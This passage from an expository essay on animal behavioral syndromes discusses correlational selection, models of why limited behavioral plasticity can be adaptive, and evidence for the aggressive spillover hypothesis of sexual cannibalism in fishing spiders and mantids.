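and the change in G₂₂ has the same form as the change in G₁₁. Take boldness and aggression again, with γ₁₂ = 0.3, a genetic variance of 0.4 in each trait and no genetic covariance. One round of selection creates a covariance of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.048, which is a genetic correlation of 0.12 among the surviving parents. The variances do not change in that first round. But once the covariance has the same sign as γ₁₂, further selection increases the variances as well. Brodie proposes that this helps to explain why the garter snakes vary so much in both pattern and behavior. If the signs differ, selection reduces both variances and weakens the existing correlation.

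The new covariance consists of linkage disequilibrium, which reproduction breaks down. If an animal inherits a variant for boldness and a variant for aggression from its mother, on different chromosomes, half of its eggs or sperm will carry only one of the two, because each receives one chromosome from each pair at random. Linkage disequilibrium between unlinked genes therefore halves in every generation of random mating. A genetic correlation of 0.4 that depends entirely on such genes falls to about 0.2 one generation after selection stops and to 0.1 after another. Genes close together on a chromosome stay associated for longer. If recombination separates them in only 1 percent of eggs and sperm, the association takes 69 generations to halve.

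Continued selection creates new covariance in each generation, while recombination removes half of the existing covariance. With many unlinked genes of small effect, the two processes in the example balance at a genetic correlation of about 0.13. Raising γ₁₂ to 0.5 would increase the correlation only to about 0.24. Many genetic correlations between behaviors are much stronger, so correlational selection on unlinked genes is unlikely to fully explain them unless the selection is extremely strong or similar animals tend to mate with each other.

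Sinervo and Svensson (2002), in *Correlational selection and the evolution of genomic architecture*, likewise expect these associations to disappear within a few generations unless selection is strong and persistent. They argue that other organisms, such as parasites, predators and rivals, often provide such selection because they evolve too, which keeps the selection going. Their main example is the side-blotched lizard, *Uta stansburiana*, which has several inherited throat colors. Strong frequency-dependent selection causes the frequencies of the colors to cycle about every five years in males and every two in females. Sinervo and Svensson report that strong correlational selection on the lizards' life history, immune function and body form has shaped the genetic correlations that go with each color.

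### How an adaptation can become a constraint

A correlation can last much longer if selection also changes what individual genes do. Where matched levels of boldness and aggression give the highest fitness, new mutations that raise or lower both behaviors are more likely to persist than those that raise one and lower the other. Over many generations, pleiotropic genes could come to account for much of the correlation. Selection may also favor a chromosomal inversion that keeps a good set of variants together.

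To build a correlation, selection must favor the same combination of traits for a long time, and mutations with suitable effects must occur. Computer simulations show that when the fittest trait combinations form a ridge, inherited variation, described by the G matrix, gradually lines up with it. New mutations can even come to affect the traits mostly in the favored combination, especially if genes modify one another's effects. But the match is imperfect, because chance changes the G matrix from generation to generation in small populations, and the matrix stretches in the direction of movement if the best trait values keep moving.

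Now suppose that the environment changes, and aggressive animals do better if they are shy. How the population responds depends on what produced the old correlation. Say the correlation is 0.6, of which 0.4 comes from linkage disequilibrium between unlinked genes and 0.2 from pleiotropy. Even if selection only stopped favoring the old combination, the correlation would fall to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25 over the next three generations, and would soon be close to 0.2. If the full 0.6 came from pleiotropy, recombination would not reduce it, and the population would adapt slowly, like the spiders in the earlier example.

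A correlation can therefore begin as an adaptation and later become a constraint. The adaptive account would then be right about its origin and the constraint account about its present effect. But if selection can build a pleiotropic link, it can presumably also break one, given the right mutations and enough time. An old adaptation should therefore be a serious constraint mainly where environments change faster than selection can alter the link.

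### What the genomes show

Some genomes have the structure this theory predicts. The ruff, a wading bird, has three kinds of male. "Independent" males have dark breeding plumage and defend territories, "satellites" are paler and do not defend them, and "faeders" look like females and mate by stealth. A single large inversion keeps the differences in plumage and behavior together. A male with a female's plumage and a territorial male's aggression would presumably do badly at both strategies. In *Heliconius* butterflies, genes that influence which females a male courts lie close to a gene for wing color, which helps keep the color and the preference for it together.

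Breeding experiments suggest that some genetic correlations are less durable. In male white campions, *Silene latifolia*, plants with more flowers also tend to have leaves with more area for their weight, which increases mortality. Steven, Anderson and colleagues bred for combinations of the two traits for four generations and report that the covariance rapidly reversed (*Rapid reversal of a potentially constraining genetic covariance between leaf and flower*, 2019). Members of the same team had earlier broken down a genetic correlation between the sexes in this species within a few generations. Such rapid change suggests linkage disequilibrium. In another plant, however, correlations between floral traits stayed stable for several generations, which suggests pleiotropy.

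The two mechanisms can act together. Saltz, Hessel and Kelly (2017), in *Trait Correlations in the Genomics Era*, reviewed studies that had identified the genetic variants behind particular correlations. They found variants that were pleiotropic, linked to others, or both, and many correlations involved large numbers of genes. Typical behavioral syndromes, in which animals vary continuously, may well have this kind of mixed genetic basis. If so, the ruff is a poor guide to them, since one inversion accounts for its three types of male.

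Selection on combinations can also weaken links between traits. In experiments that let mutations accumulate, new mutations often affect many traits at once, and do so more strongly than the genetic variation in ordinary populations. This suggests that selection removes many harmful mutations of this kind before they become common, as the adaptive account would predict.

Most of the genomic evidence so far is indirect. An inversion reduces recombination, but it may have spread for reasons unrelated to the combination of traits it now preserves. To show that selection built a correlation, researchers would need to connect genes, traits and fitness in one natural population, and they have done so in very few species, including *Timema* stick insects. Their color genes have additive effects on color, but predators make the fitness effect of one gene depend on the others. This is good evidence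 that selection can act on combinations of genes in the wild, but comparable evidence for an ordinary behavioral syndrome is missing.

### What a good fit establishes

Many studies of syndromes include no data on genes or fitness. Researchers predict which combination of behaviors should be beneficial and then check whether the animals show it, as Bergmüller and Taborsky did with cichlid helpers.

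They tested 12 immature fish for exploration three times over about three months, counting how many of ten halved flower pots each fish visited in 15 minutes. To measure helping, they gave each fish a temporary pair of breeders, showed it an intruder of its own size, and later covered its shelter with sand. They then removed the breeders and repeated the intruder and sand tests. Individual fish were fairly consistent in exploration (a repeatability of 0.68), digging (0.60) and threat displays (0.51), but not in physical attacks, so the results for aggression cover only threats.

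Bergmüller and Taborsky predicted three correlations, but only the one between exploration and threats appeared (0.71). With 12 fish, its true value could be from about 0.2 to 0.9. The result fits the adaptive account but does little to support that account over the constraint account, because a hormone that made fish both more active and more aggressive would produce the same correlation, whether or not the combination was useful.

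The link between threats and digging, which appeared only with the breeders present, is harder to explain as a constraint. Bergmüller and Taborsky suggest that helpers specialize more when they have to help to be allowed to stay in the group. But every fish was tested with the breeders first and without them about a week later, so growing familiarity with the tests could also have changed the correlation. Body size may also play a part, since small helpers in this species tend to dig more and large ones tend to defend more.

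The study also did not follow the fish to see which would leave and which would stay. Bergmüller and Taborsky cite earlier work on the benefits of each behavior rather than measuring fitness. Exploring may help a fish move to a nearby group, for example, and helping secures access to a shelter. In Lande and Arnold's regression, this is evidence about β₁ and β₂, but the adaptive account of the correlation depends on γ₁₂. That account requires exploring to benefit an aggressive helper more than a peaceful one. Testing this would take far more than 12 fish, since Brodie only just detected such an effect with 646 snakes.

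Even a well-measured γ₁₂ would not prove that the combination of traits affects fitness. Svensson warns that selection gradients are correlations and can mislead if an unmeasured trait, or simply good health, affects both the measured traits and fitness. Experiments can deal with this problem. Malte Andersson, for instance, cut and glued the tail feathers of male widowbirds and showed that longer tails increased mating success. An equivalent test for the garter snakes would be to paint stripes on plain snakes and see whether this improves the survival of those that flee in a straight line.

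The theoretical biologist Alan Grafen raised a different objection in 1988, arguing that Lande and Arnold's method detects selection in progress, while most biologists want to know whether a trait is an adaptation. Svensson replies that the distinction is less sharp than it looks. Saying that a trait is now at its best value means that selection now acts against departures from it, which the regression can test. This seems right about present usefulness, but it leaves open how the trait arose. Two behaviors might have become correlated as a side effect of a shared hormone, and the combination might have become useful only later. A regression on living animals could then give the same γ₁₂ as if selection had built the correlation from the start.

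## Can limited plasticity itself be adaptive?

Limited plasticity can be adaptive, although the constraint account describes it as a failure to adapt. Flexibility helps an animal only if it can tell which behavior suits the situation, can switch in time and does not lose too much by switching. Otherwise, selection can favor animals that behave the same way in every situation, even if they are capable of changing.

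### Costs and limits

In 1998 Thomas DeWitt, Andrew Sih and David Sloan Wilson distinguished the costs of plasticity from its limits. A cost is the fitness a flexible organism loses compared with an inflexible one that produces the same trait. For example, a fish that stops to check for predators loses feeding time, even if it then feeds exactly as an unresponsive fish would. A limit is an inability to produce the best trait for the conditions. The fish may misread signs of a predator, react too late or, as Duckworth argues, need weeks to rewire its nervous system.

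Errors alone can make flexibility a bad strategy. Suppose that a predator is near half the time. Feeding gains an animal 1 unit of fitness when it is safe and costs it 3 units on average when a predator is near. Hiding gains and costs nothing. The animal can smell predators, but the smell is a correct guide only with probability q, whether or not a predator is there. If the animal feeds whenever the smell indicates safety and hides otherwise, its average payoff is

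½ × q × 1 + ½ × (1 − q) × (−3) = 2q − 1.5

An animal that always hides gets 0, so following the cue pays only if q is above 0.75. Always feeding would yield −1.

Now suppose that the cue is right 70 percent of the time. An animal that always hides makes a mistake half the time, because it hides even when no predator is near. An animal that follows the cue makes mistakes only 30 percent of the time, but half of those mistakes consist of feeding near a predator, and its average payoff is −0.1. The animal that always hides therefore has higher fitness, even though it makes more mistakes. Biologists who test animals with and without predators know whether a predator is present, while the animals have only the cue, so the biologists can easily misjudge a sensible habit as harmful.

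Delay has the same effect as error. If the animal detects predators perfectly but takes an hour to change its behavior, it always does what would have been best an hour ago. If there is a 30 percent chance that a predator has arrived or left since then, the animal is right 70 percent of the time and again does worse than one that always hides. The required accuracy rises further if gathering information reduces the payoff. With a reduction of 0.1 units per check, following the cue yields 2q − 1.6, so q must exceed 0.8.

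The best habit also depends on how common predators are. If one is near only 10 percent of the time, always feeding yields 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and following the cue yields 1.2q − 0.3. A cue that is less than 75 percent accurate is still not worth following, but the best habit is now to feed all the time, which looks reckless whenever a predator is near. Sih and colleagues draw on models of bodily development to suggest that the situations animals meet most often, and those that affect fitness most, should most influence behavior in general. The salamander larvae's activity near sunfish might be a habit of this kind, if fish are rare in their pools or hard to detect.

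Real animals do misread cues. In *Plasticity constrained*, Langerhans and DeWitt (2002) raised freshwater snails to test how precisely they recognize predators. The snails responded to overly general cues and can develop harmful defenses as a result.

Flexibility can also lose value as it becomes more common. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* (Dingemanse and Wolf, 2010) describes a model in which some animals put effort into finding out which of two options, such as feeding patches, is currently better, while others behave in a way that works well on average. As more animals respond to this information, they crowd the better patch and gain less from responding, so responsive and unresponsive animals can coexist. If responding becomes easier with practice, the same individuals will keep responding.

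### Noisy cues and unequal risks

In the cue example, all the animals face the same payoffs, so they should adopt the same habit. This makes them inflexible but does not produce a syndrome, which requires lasting differences among individuals. McElreath and Strimling (2006) added such differences in *How noisy information and individual asymmetries can make 'personality' an adaptation*. The animals in their model vary in state, meaning any characteristic that affects the payoffs of behavior, such as size, experience or health. In their main illustration, larger animals are more likely to escape from predators.

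Let L be the expected loss from feeding near a predator, in units of the gain from feeding safely. In the cue example, L was 3. An animal whose life is worth ten safe meals, and which has a 30 percent chance of being caught, also has an L of 3. If p is the chance that a predator is near, the model's conditions become

always hide if L > [q/(1 − q)] × [(1 − p)/p]

always feed if L < [(1 − q)/q] × [(1 − p)/p]

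(The published condition for always feeding has the last fraction upside down, which makes no difference when p is one half.) Animals between the two limits do best by following the cue. When a predator is near half the time, the limits are as follows.

| Accuracy of the cue | Always feed if L is below | Always hide if L is above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 9 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 70% | 0.43 | 2.33 |
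| 60% | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a population has equal numbers of large, medium and small animals, whose losses are 0.3, 1 and 3 respectively. If the cue is 90 percent accurate, they should all follow it, regardless of size. If it is 70 percent accurate, the large animals should always feed and the small ones should always hide. Only the medium animals should follow the cue, feeding on 70 percent of safe occasions and 30 percent of dangerous ones. Feeding rates in safe and dangerous situations then have a correlation of 0.90 across individuals, which is a strong syndrome.

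The model therefore predicts that syndromes will be stronger where information is worse, and that flexible animals will be those at intermediate risk. A hormone that raised activity in every situation would not obviously produce the second pattern.

McElreath and Strimling present the model as proof that the idea is logically consistent, but say it is hard to know how many real syndromes it explains. As Dingemanse and Wolf point out, the model does not address where differences in state come from or why they last. Size may be stable, but energy reserves can change within a day. Many researchers also find syndromes among animals of the same sex, age and size. McElreath and Strimling answer that the important differences may be hidden ones, such as immune condition or past experience. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute unless researchers can measure or change the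 hidden state.

The main version of the model also covers only one decision, whether to feed, in two situations. It can link behaviors from different contexts only if animals sometimes confuse those contexts. McElreath and Strimling suggest that such confusion could occur during mating, because an animal may be unable to tell whether another wants to mate with it or eat it.

### When it pays to be predictable

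An animal may also benefit from consistency because others respond to its reputation. In *The behavioural ecology of personality*, Dall, Houston and McNamara (2004) made this argument using the hawk-dove game, a standard model of animal conflict. Two animals compete for a resource worth 2 units, and each either fights ("hawk") or gives way ("dove"). A hawk takes the whole resource from a dove, and two doves get 1 each on average. When two hawks fight, the winner takes the resource and the loser loses 4 units to injury, so each gets −1 on average. If animals know nothing about their opponents, the population settles at playing hawk half the time. Hawk and dove then both yield 0.5 on average, so no individual benefits from being consistent.

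If some animals are more aggressive than others, it becomes useful to watch rivals fight, because an eavesdropper can give way to those that last played hawk and attack those that last played dove. An animal that plays hawk with probability x in each contest gets an average of 2x² against such eavesdroppers. It gets 2 if it always plays hawk, 0 if it always plays dove and 0.5 if it does each half the time. Because this curve bends upward, an animal whose opponents include eavesdroppers does best by always playing hawk or always playing dove. Which is better depends on its other opponents, since hawks do badly when they often meet other hawks.

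Dall and colleagues gave a verbal argument that limited plasticity can itself be adaptive. Dingemanse and Wolf report that this argument was supported by a later mathematical model, in which populations evolved into a mixture of consistent hawks, consistent doves and eavesdroppers.

Eavesdropping is useless unless animals already differ, but Dingemanse and Wolf argue that natural populations usually contain plenty of variation, for example from mutation. They describe a similar model of trust, in which enough variation in trustworthiness makes checking on partners worth the effort. This checking then allows trustworthy and untrustworthy animals to coexist.

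*The Evolution of Animal Personalities*, by Wolf, van Doorn and colleagues, gives a possible example. A survey of several groups of animals found that winning a contest almost doubles an animal's chance of winning the next one, and losing reduces that chance more than fivefold, even against new opponents. Animals might use past results as a convention for settling disputes. But a fight may also change an animal's strength or its estimate of that strength, so these results are weak evidence for the model.

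The argument explains consistency in fights better than it explains correlations across contexts. It could explain a link between aggression toward rivals and boldness toward predators if rivals treated one as a sign of the other. Such a link should be strongest where animals can watch one another and weak in solitary species.

### Having more to lose

Wolf, van Doorn and colleagues (2007), in *Life-history trade-offs favour the evolution of animal personalities*, offer a more direct explanation of correlations across contexts. Their model relies on the asset-protection principle, which Colin Clark described in 1994. An animal likely to have many future offspring has more to lose by dying, so it should take fewer risks of every kind.

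Animals in the model live for two years and can breed at the end of each. Each explores its habitat with an intensity x between 0 and 1. Animals that explore more thoroughly are more likely to get a high-quality site in the second year (with probability x) but less likely to breed in the first (with probability (1 − x)^β, where β is greater than 1). The population comes to consist of superficial explorers (x = 0), which average half an offspring each year, and thorough explorers (x = 1), which average none in the first year and one in the second. Neither type takes over, because sites lose value as they become crowded, as long as the high-quality sites are not too much better than the others.

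Between the two breeding seasons, the animals can feed near a predator. In the simulations, a bold animal gained 0.1 offspring in the second year but had a 10 percent chance of dying first. A thorough explorer can therefore expect 0.9 × (1 + 0.1) = 0.99 offspring if it is bold and 1 if it is shy. A superficial explorer can expect 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.54 if it is bold and only 0.5 if it is shy. In general, boldness pays if

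b > R × γ/(1 − γ)

where b is the gain, γ is the risk of death and R is the number of offspring the animal can otherwise expect in the future.

The same reasoning applies to fights that can be fatal. Boldness and aggression could evolve separately in the simulations, yet superficial explorers became bold and aggressive, while thorough explorers became shy and peaceful. This is correlational selection, because the benefit of taking risks depends on how the animal explores. When many genes of small effect influenced each trait, the animals varied continuously, and boldness and aggression had an average correlation of 0.65 across ten simulations. Wolf and colleagues predict similar correlations among other dangerous behaviors, such as defending a nest or courting conspicuously, wherever individuals differ in their future prospects.

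Massol and Crochet objected in 2008 that the two types of explorer may never emerge. They showed that if mutations are rare and very small, the population splits into two types when β is 1.25, the value in the original simulations, but settles on a single strategy when β is 1.8. Wolf and colleagues replied with 1,100 more simulations, in which β ranged from 1 to 10 and mutations were occasionally large, and two types emerged every time. So the result is robust if large mutations sometimes occur, which they do, although biologists have measured their frequency in few species. The wider theory requires only some lasting difference in prospects, which social rank, for example, could provide.

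A more serious objection is that asset protection should make individuals more alike over time. McElreath, Luttbeg and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution of animal personalities*, point out that animals with poor prospects take risks, and those that survive gain something worth protecting. With the numbers above, boldness is favored only while an animal expects fewer than 0.9 future offspring. If we treat each game separately, a superficial explorer that starts at 0.5 and gains 0.1 from each success reaches this level after four successes, and then has no more reason to be bold than a thorough explorer. McElreath and colleagues also found that if fights matter much more than feeding near predators, all the animals become shy toward predators to survive until the fights, so boldness no longer varies and cannot correlate with aggression.

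Wolf and colleagues replied that gains add to an animal's future prospects only if it keeps them for later. An animal that uses them immediately to reproduce still has little to lose and should stay bold. Long-lived animals may also choose repeatedly between present and future reproduction, which can restore differences that risk-taking has reduced. But Wolf and colleagues accept that some animals should become more cautious with time, as hover wasps do when they near inheriting the breeding position. The model therefore explains lasting types in some life histories and changes with age in others. To apply it to a particular species, researchers need to know when the benefits of risky behavior arrive.

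Asset protection predicts that animals with the best prospects will be the most cautious, but other models predict the opposite. In one that Dingemanse and Wolf describe, animals in good condition are better at escaping predators, so boldness is less dangerous for them, and the food they gain by being bold keeps them in good condition. Animals in the best condition should therefore be the boldest. Researchers could test both predictions by changing animals' condition or prospects and seeing whether several risky behaviors change together. As of 2010, Dingemanse and Wolf knew of only a few tests of such models.

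In *Does the field of animal personality provide any new insights for behavioral ecology?*, Beekman and Jordan (2017) object that research on animal personality mostly relabels older ideas from life-history theory and game theory. This is partly fair, since Wolf and colleagues build on Clark's principle, but it does not count against the explanations. Their more important point is that a syndrome may be one behavior measured in several ways. An animal that moves quickly because of its high metabolic rate will cover more ground and enter new places sooner, and a researcher might score these as separate traits. Similarly, boldness and aggression in Wolf and colleagues' model could both measure willingness to risk death. The correlation between them would then be less surprising, though biologists would still have to explain why individuals differ in that willingness.

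### Mechanism, cost and origin

These models separate three questions that people debating the constraint and adaptive accounts often treat as one: what mechanism links the behaviors, whether the link reduces fitness now, and whether selection produced it. Dingemanse and Wolf note that state-based models generally do not predict whether the link between state and behavior is genetic or comes from plasticity. An adaptive explanation is therefore compatible with behaviors being linked by a pleiotropic gene or a shared hormone.

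Beekman and Jordan describe two cases in which very different mechanisms link traits. White-throated sparrows come in two color types. White-striped males are aggressive, seek extra mates and provide little care for their young, while tan-striped males are less aggressive and provide more care. A cluster of linked genes keeps these traits together. In the cichlid *Astatotilapia burtoni*, dominant males are aggressive, brightly colored and fast-swimming, and subordinate males are submissive, drab and slow. But when a male's social position changes, his hormones and the activity of genes in his brain change rapidly, and he can switch from one set of traits to the other. So a study of many males at one time could find a strong correlation between aggression and swimming speed, even though each male can change both.

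We can't tell from either mechanism whether the link lowers fitness. The two types of male sparrow have equal reproductive success. A male that combined the extra matings of one type with the parental care of the other would presumably do better than either, but a male can't seek matings elsewhere while caring for his young, so the linked genes may not be what prevents this combination.

To show that a rigid link between behaviors reduces fitness, researchers need to compare the animal with a realistic alternative, meaning a more flexible animal that has the same imperfect information and bears the disadvantages of flexibility. In *The Evolution of Animal Personalities*, Wolf, van Doorn and colleagues give two reasons why a rigid link might persist. A more flexible system might be better but unable to evolve because the intermediate steps would reduce fitness, or it might be no better once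 its disadvantages are included. The link reduces fitness only in the first case. An animal can behave in ways that look harmful in either case, so observing such behavior cannot distinguish them.

Limited plasticity that evolved as an adaptation can also later become a disadvantageous constraint. In the cue example, if the water clears and the cue's accuracy rises from 70 to 90 percent, following it yields 0.3, and animals that still hide all the time forgo that payoff on each occasion.

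## Does aggression toward prey spill over into mating?

The best-known example of a harmful carryover comes from fishing spiders. In laboratory trials with the European raft spider, *Dolomedes fimbriatus*, some virgin females attacked every male they met and never mated. Many female spiders eat their mates during or after copulation, when they already have sperm. A female that attacks every male before copulation leaves no offspring, so selection should act strongly against this behavior.

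Arnqvist and Henriksson (1997), who ran these trials, proposed in *Sexual cannibalism in the fishing spider* that the attacks are a side effect of selection on young spiders. Biologists call this the aggressive spillover hypothesis.

### From voracious juvenile to aggressive adult

A female fishing spider stops growing after her last molt, so her adult size depends on how much she ate when young. Larger females tend to have more offspring, so when food is short, a juvenile benefits from voracity, a readiness to attack prey. According to the hypothesis, she cannot reduce this aggression when she matures, so she also attacks males that court her. Arnqvist and Henriksson suggest that genetic covariance could link juvenile aggression to adult aggression, or aggression toward other species to aggression toward her own. Either link could produce a correlated response like the one in the earlier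 spider example.

Hypothetical numbers show how voracity could persist. Suppose that a voracious female produces 400 young if she mates but has a 10 percent chance of dying unmated, while a gentle female always mates and produces 300. The voracious female averages 360, so selection favors voracity despite the lost matings, as long as fewer than 25 percent of voracious females die unmated. But a female that was voracious toward prey and gentle toward males would average 400. According to the hypothesis, such females don't take over because the two behaviors are genetically linked.

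Researchers can test the steps of this argument separately. Voracious juveniles should stay voracious as adults and have more offspring. Females that attack prey quickly should also attack males quickly. Attacks on males should reduce the number of offspring, and the two kinds of aggression should be genetically correlated.

### Other reasons to attack a suitor

A female might attack a male for food. Newman and Elgar developed this idea in a 1991 model in which a female weighs a male's value as a meal against his value as a mate. If the model is right, hungry females should attack more often than well-fed ones, females with many potential mates should attack more often than those with few, and eating a male should increase the number of offspring a female has.

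Arnqvist and Henriksson tested this model by giving adult females different amounts of food and then offering them males. Only one of the model's assumptions held, and none of its five predictions did. The females' treatment of males did not depend on how much they had been fed, their size, whether they had mated, or the size of the male. Arnqvist's earlier 1992 study also makes food an unlikely motive in this species. Females ate the male in only 6.6 percent of 76 attacks, so they drove away many possible mates for very little food.

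Females could also attack males as a form of mate choice, in which case they should mainly attack inferior ones. This is hard to test because small or weak males may just be easier to catch. A third possibility is that females mistake males for prey. Male raft spiders court partly by sending ripples across the water, which a female might take for those of a prey animal.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but only the spillover hypothesis predicts that a female's aggression toward males depends on how aggressively she hunts, regardless of her hunger or the male's quality.

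### Sixty females from youth to death

Johnson and Sih (2005), in *Precopulatory sexual cannibalism in fishing spiders (Dolomedes triton)*, carried out the first detailed test of this prediction, using a North American relative of the raft spider. They followed 60 females for about five or six months, from four to six weeks before maturity until death. Twice a week they placed a cricket on the water 30 centimeters in front of each female and timed how long she took to attack it. After a female matured, they also gave her a new male four times a week and timed her attacks on him. In the first five trials with males, they separated any pair that began to mate so that they could test each female repeatedly as a virgin.

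The females attacked in 32 percent of courtships and killed the male in 50 of 109 attacks. Voracious juveniles tended to become voracious adults (correlation 0.38), and the tendency to attack males correlated with juvenile (0.35) and adult (0.39) voracity. Johnson and Sih also tapped each female on the abdomen, which usually made her dive, and recorded how long she stayed under water. They counted females that spent less time under water as bolder, and these females were more voracious (0.32) and attacked males more readily (0.24). The syndrome therefore seems to span feeding, mating and avoiding predators.

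The hypothesis that females attack males for food had less support. Females in poor condition were no more likely to attack males than those in good condition, and the number of males a female ate, from none to four, did not predict how many young she had. But Johnson's other experiments on this species, in the doctoral dissertation *Pre-copulatory Sexual Cannibalism in Fishing Spiders* (Johnson 2003), gave the hypothesis some support, because females that ate a male became more fecund. Females also adjusted their attacks to the availability of mates, but not of food, so their aggression toward males was at least partly flexible. Mate choice had even less support as an explanation for the attacks. When Johnson gave virgin females a large male and a small one on successive days, they were no more likely to attack the small one.

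The benefit of juvenile voracity is less well established than the link between voracity and attacks. Johnson and Sih used one-tailed tests for the spillover predictions, which count only results in the predicted direction and so halve the P value. The three main correlations would also be significant in a two-tailed test, but the one between juvenile feeding and adult size (0.23) would not, since its P value would rise from 0.049 to about 0.10. Voracious juveniles did feed in more trials (0.92), but this is true almost by definition, because a spider that doesn't attack the cricket can't eat it. Larger females had more young (0.50). If juvenile voracity affects the number of young only through feeding and adult size, the correlation between voracity and number of young should be about 0.92 × 0.23 × 0.50, or 0.11.

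The corresponding chain for adults, from voracity through feeding and egg sac mass to number of young, gives about 0.20. So voracity toward prey seems to help adult females at least as much as juveniles. Johnson and Sih had already extended the hypothesis to allow for this. In their version, an adult female's problem is that she cannot be both aggressive toward crickets and gentle toward males.

The study included no genetic data, so it cannot show that the correlations are genetic. They are also fairly weak. If the genetic correlation between adult voracity and attacks on males were 0.39, the autonomy of each trait would be 1 − 0.39², or 0.85, and selection could change one almost freely while the other stayed the same. The true correlation may be higher, because a limited number of trials gives only a rough estimate of each female's average behavior. But a correlation as weak as the measured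 one could not maintain a costly behavior for long.

### Tests in other species

Kralj-Fišer, Schneider and colleagues (2011), in *Mate quality, not aggressive spillover, explains sexual cannibalism in a size-dimorphic spider*, studied *Nephilengys livida*, a hermit spider from Madagascar whose females are about four times as long as the males. They tested 20 females twice each with prey, another female and a paintbrush that stood in for a predator. Females differed consistently in how quickly they attacked prey, and those that bit prey sooner were also more aggressive toward other females. Neither trait predicted which females ate their mates, but females were more likely to eat males that had been less aggressive toward a rival. In this species, aggression seems to carry over from feeding to contests between females but not to mating.

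Kralj-Fišer and colleagues suggested that spillover might still explain cannibalism in species where the sexes are closer in size and both mate with several partners. They included the raft spider, the species that inspired the hypothesis. Some of the same researchers then tested the raft spider in *Mate choice and sexual size dimorphism, not personality, explain female aggression* (Lokovšek, Kuntner and colleagues, 2016). Females again differed consistently in voracity, but contrary to the hypothesis's central prediction, voracity did not correlate with their aggression toward males. Whether a female attacked depended on her size relative to the male's.

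Other recent work on raft spiders also fits the hypothesis poorly. In the early studies, according to Johnson, females attacked courting males in about 75 percent of trials. Fisher and Price (2019), in *Density-dependent aggression, courtship, and sex ratio in a fishing spider*, saw attacks in only 14 percent of encounters, and no male died. The reason for the difference is unclear. Šramel, Kablar and colleagues (2024), in *Sex differences in the behavioural traits across ontogenetic stages*, tested raft spiders repeatedly from youth to adulthood. They report low but significant repeatability for boldness and attacks on a simulated predator, but they do not list voracity toward prey among the repeatable behaviors. If voracity changes greatly as spiders mature, selection on juveniles will have little effect on how adults treat males.

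Golobinek, Gregorič and Kralj-Fišer (2021), in *Body Size, Not Personality, Explains Both Male Mating Success and Sexual Cannibalism*, found a similar result in the Mediterranean black widow. They measured the voracity of 54 females twice and then ran 30 mating trials. Voracity was consistent but unrelated to attacks on males or to cannibalism. Females were more likely to attack and eat males that were small relative to themselves.

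*Behavioural correlations and aggression in praying mantids* (Fisher, Holwell and Price, 2020) tested the spillover hypothesis in mantises rather than spiders. It compared the Springbok mantis, *Miomantis caffra*, whose females often eat males before mating, with a less cannibalistic species, *Orthodera novaezealandiae*. The Springbok mantis was also more aggressive toward prey, as the hypothesis would suggest. But among Springbok females, those more aggressive toward prey were no more likely to eat males, and a female's aggression as a juvenile did not predict her aggression as an adult. Comparing only the species' averages would therefore have suggested a link that did not exist among individuals.

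In *Effects of male and female personality on sexual cannibalism in the Springbok mantis*, Pollo, Burke and Holwell timed how quickly 35 females caught a fly, over 754 tests. In the last stage before adulthood, lasting differences among females explained only 9 percent of the variation in these times, and among adults they detected no such differences. In 13 of the 18 pairs that interacted, the female ate the male before mating. A female's aggression toward prey as a juvenile did not predict whether she ate the male, but older females were less likely to do so.

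These studies differ in which steps of the hypothesis they could test.

| Study | Species | Was voracity consistent? | When did females kill males? | Did voracity predict attacks or cannibalism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Sih | Fishing spider *D. triton* | Yes | Before mating | Yes |
| Kralj-Fišer and colleagues | Hermit spider | Yes | During mating | No |
| Lokovšek and colleagues | Raft spider | Yes | Attacks common during or after mating | No |
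| Golobinek and colleagues | Mediterranean black widow | Yes | During mating | No |
| Fisher and colleagues | Springbok mantis | No | Before mating | No |
| Pollo and colleagues | Springbok mantis | Barely | Before mating | No |

The hermit spider and black widow studies are evidence against a general link between hunting and cannibalism. They are weak evidence on the original puzzle of why females kill males before mating, because a female that kills a male during copulation may already have his sperm. Springbok mantis females kill males before mating, but they have hardly any lasting differences in voracity that could carry over. The raft spider study is therefore the strongest evidence against the hypothesis.

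Small samples also weaken some of the negative results. Only 12 of the hermit spiders had both personality tests and a mating trial, and the analysis of cannibalism in the second mantis study covered 18 pairs. If the true correlation were 0.39, as in *D. triton*, a standard test would fail to detect it about 76 percent of the time with 12 animals, 64 percent with 18 and 43 percent with the 30 widow trials. The chance that all three studies would miss it is about one in five, and probably higher, because they recorded cannibalism only as a yes or no. A moderate correlation could therefore exist in these species, but there is no good evidence of one.

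### The standard of proof

Kralj-Fišer, Schneider and Kuntner (2013), in *Challenging the Aggressive Spillover Hypothesis*, list the evidence needed to make a convincing case for the hypothesis. Females should differ consistently in both voracity and their tendency to attack males before mating, and the two traits should be heritable and correlated with each other. Females that kill courting males should have fewer offspring. Researchers should also check whether hunger, mating status, size or male quality explains the attacks.

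Kralj-Fišer and colleagues reviewed the research published by then and found evidence from some species that voracity is repeatable and heritable and that it correlates with killing males before mating. They found no evidence that attacks on males are repeatable, heritable or harmful on balance. Few behavioral syndromes of any kind would meet all these criteria, but a claim about genetic constraint needs genetic evidence.

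*Challenging a Recent Challenge to the Aggressive Spillover Hypothesis* (Johnson, 2013) and *The Aggressive Spillover Hypothesis* (Pruitt and Keiser, 2013) responded in the same journal. Jonathan Pruitt was a prominent defender of the hypothesis. McMaster University, where Pruitt later worked, found that Pruitt had fabricated and falsified data in other work. The university's *Research Integrity* names eight papers, none about sexual cannibalism. Journals had retracted 15 of Pruitt's papers by May 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *Spider researcher Jonathan Pruitt faked data in multiple papers, university finds*.

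Older lists of evidence for spillover, including the one in the hermit spider paper, make the support look broader than it is because they cite Pruitt's work. Without that work, the main positive evidence is Johnson and Sih's study and research on the wolf spider *Lycosa hispanica*, which Golobinek and colleagues list among the species in which voracity correlates with cannibalism before mating.

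### How much does an attack cost?

If attacking suitors does a female little harm, the behavior doesn't need a genetic constraint to explain it. Arnqvist and Henriksson report that sexual cannibalism harmed females in a natural population of raft spiders. Johnson and Sih did not test for such harm in *D. triton*, and doing so would have been difficult with their design because they prevented the females from mating in the early trials.

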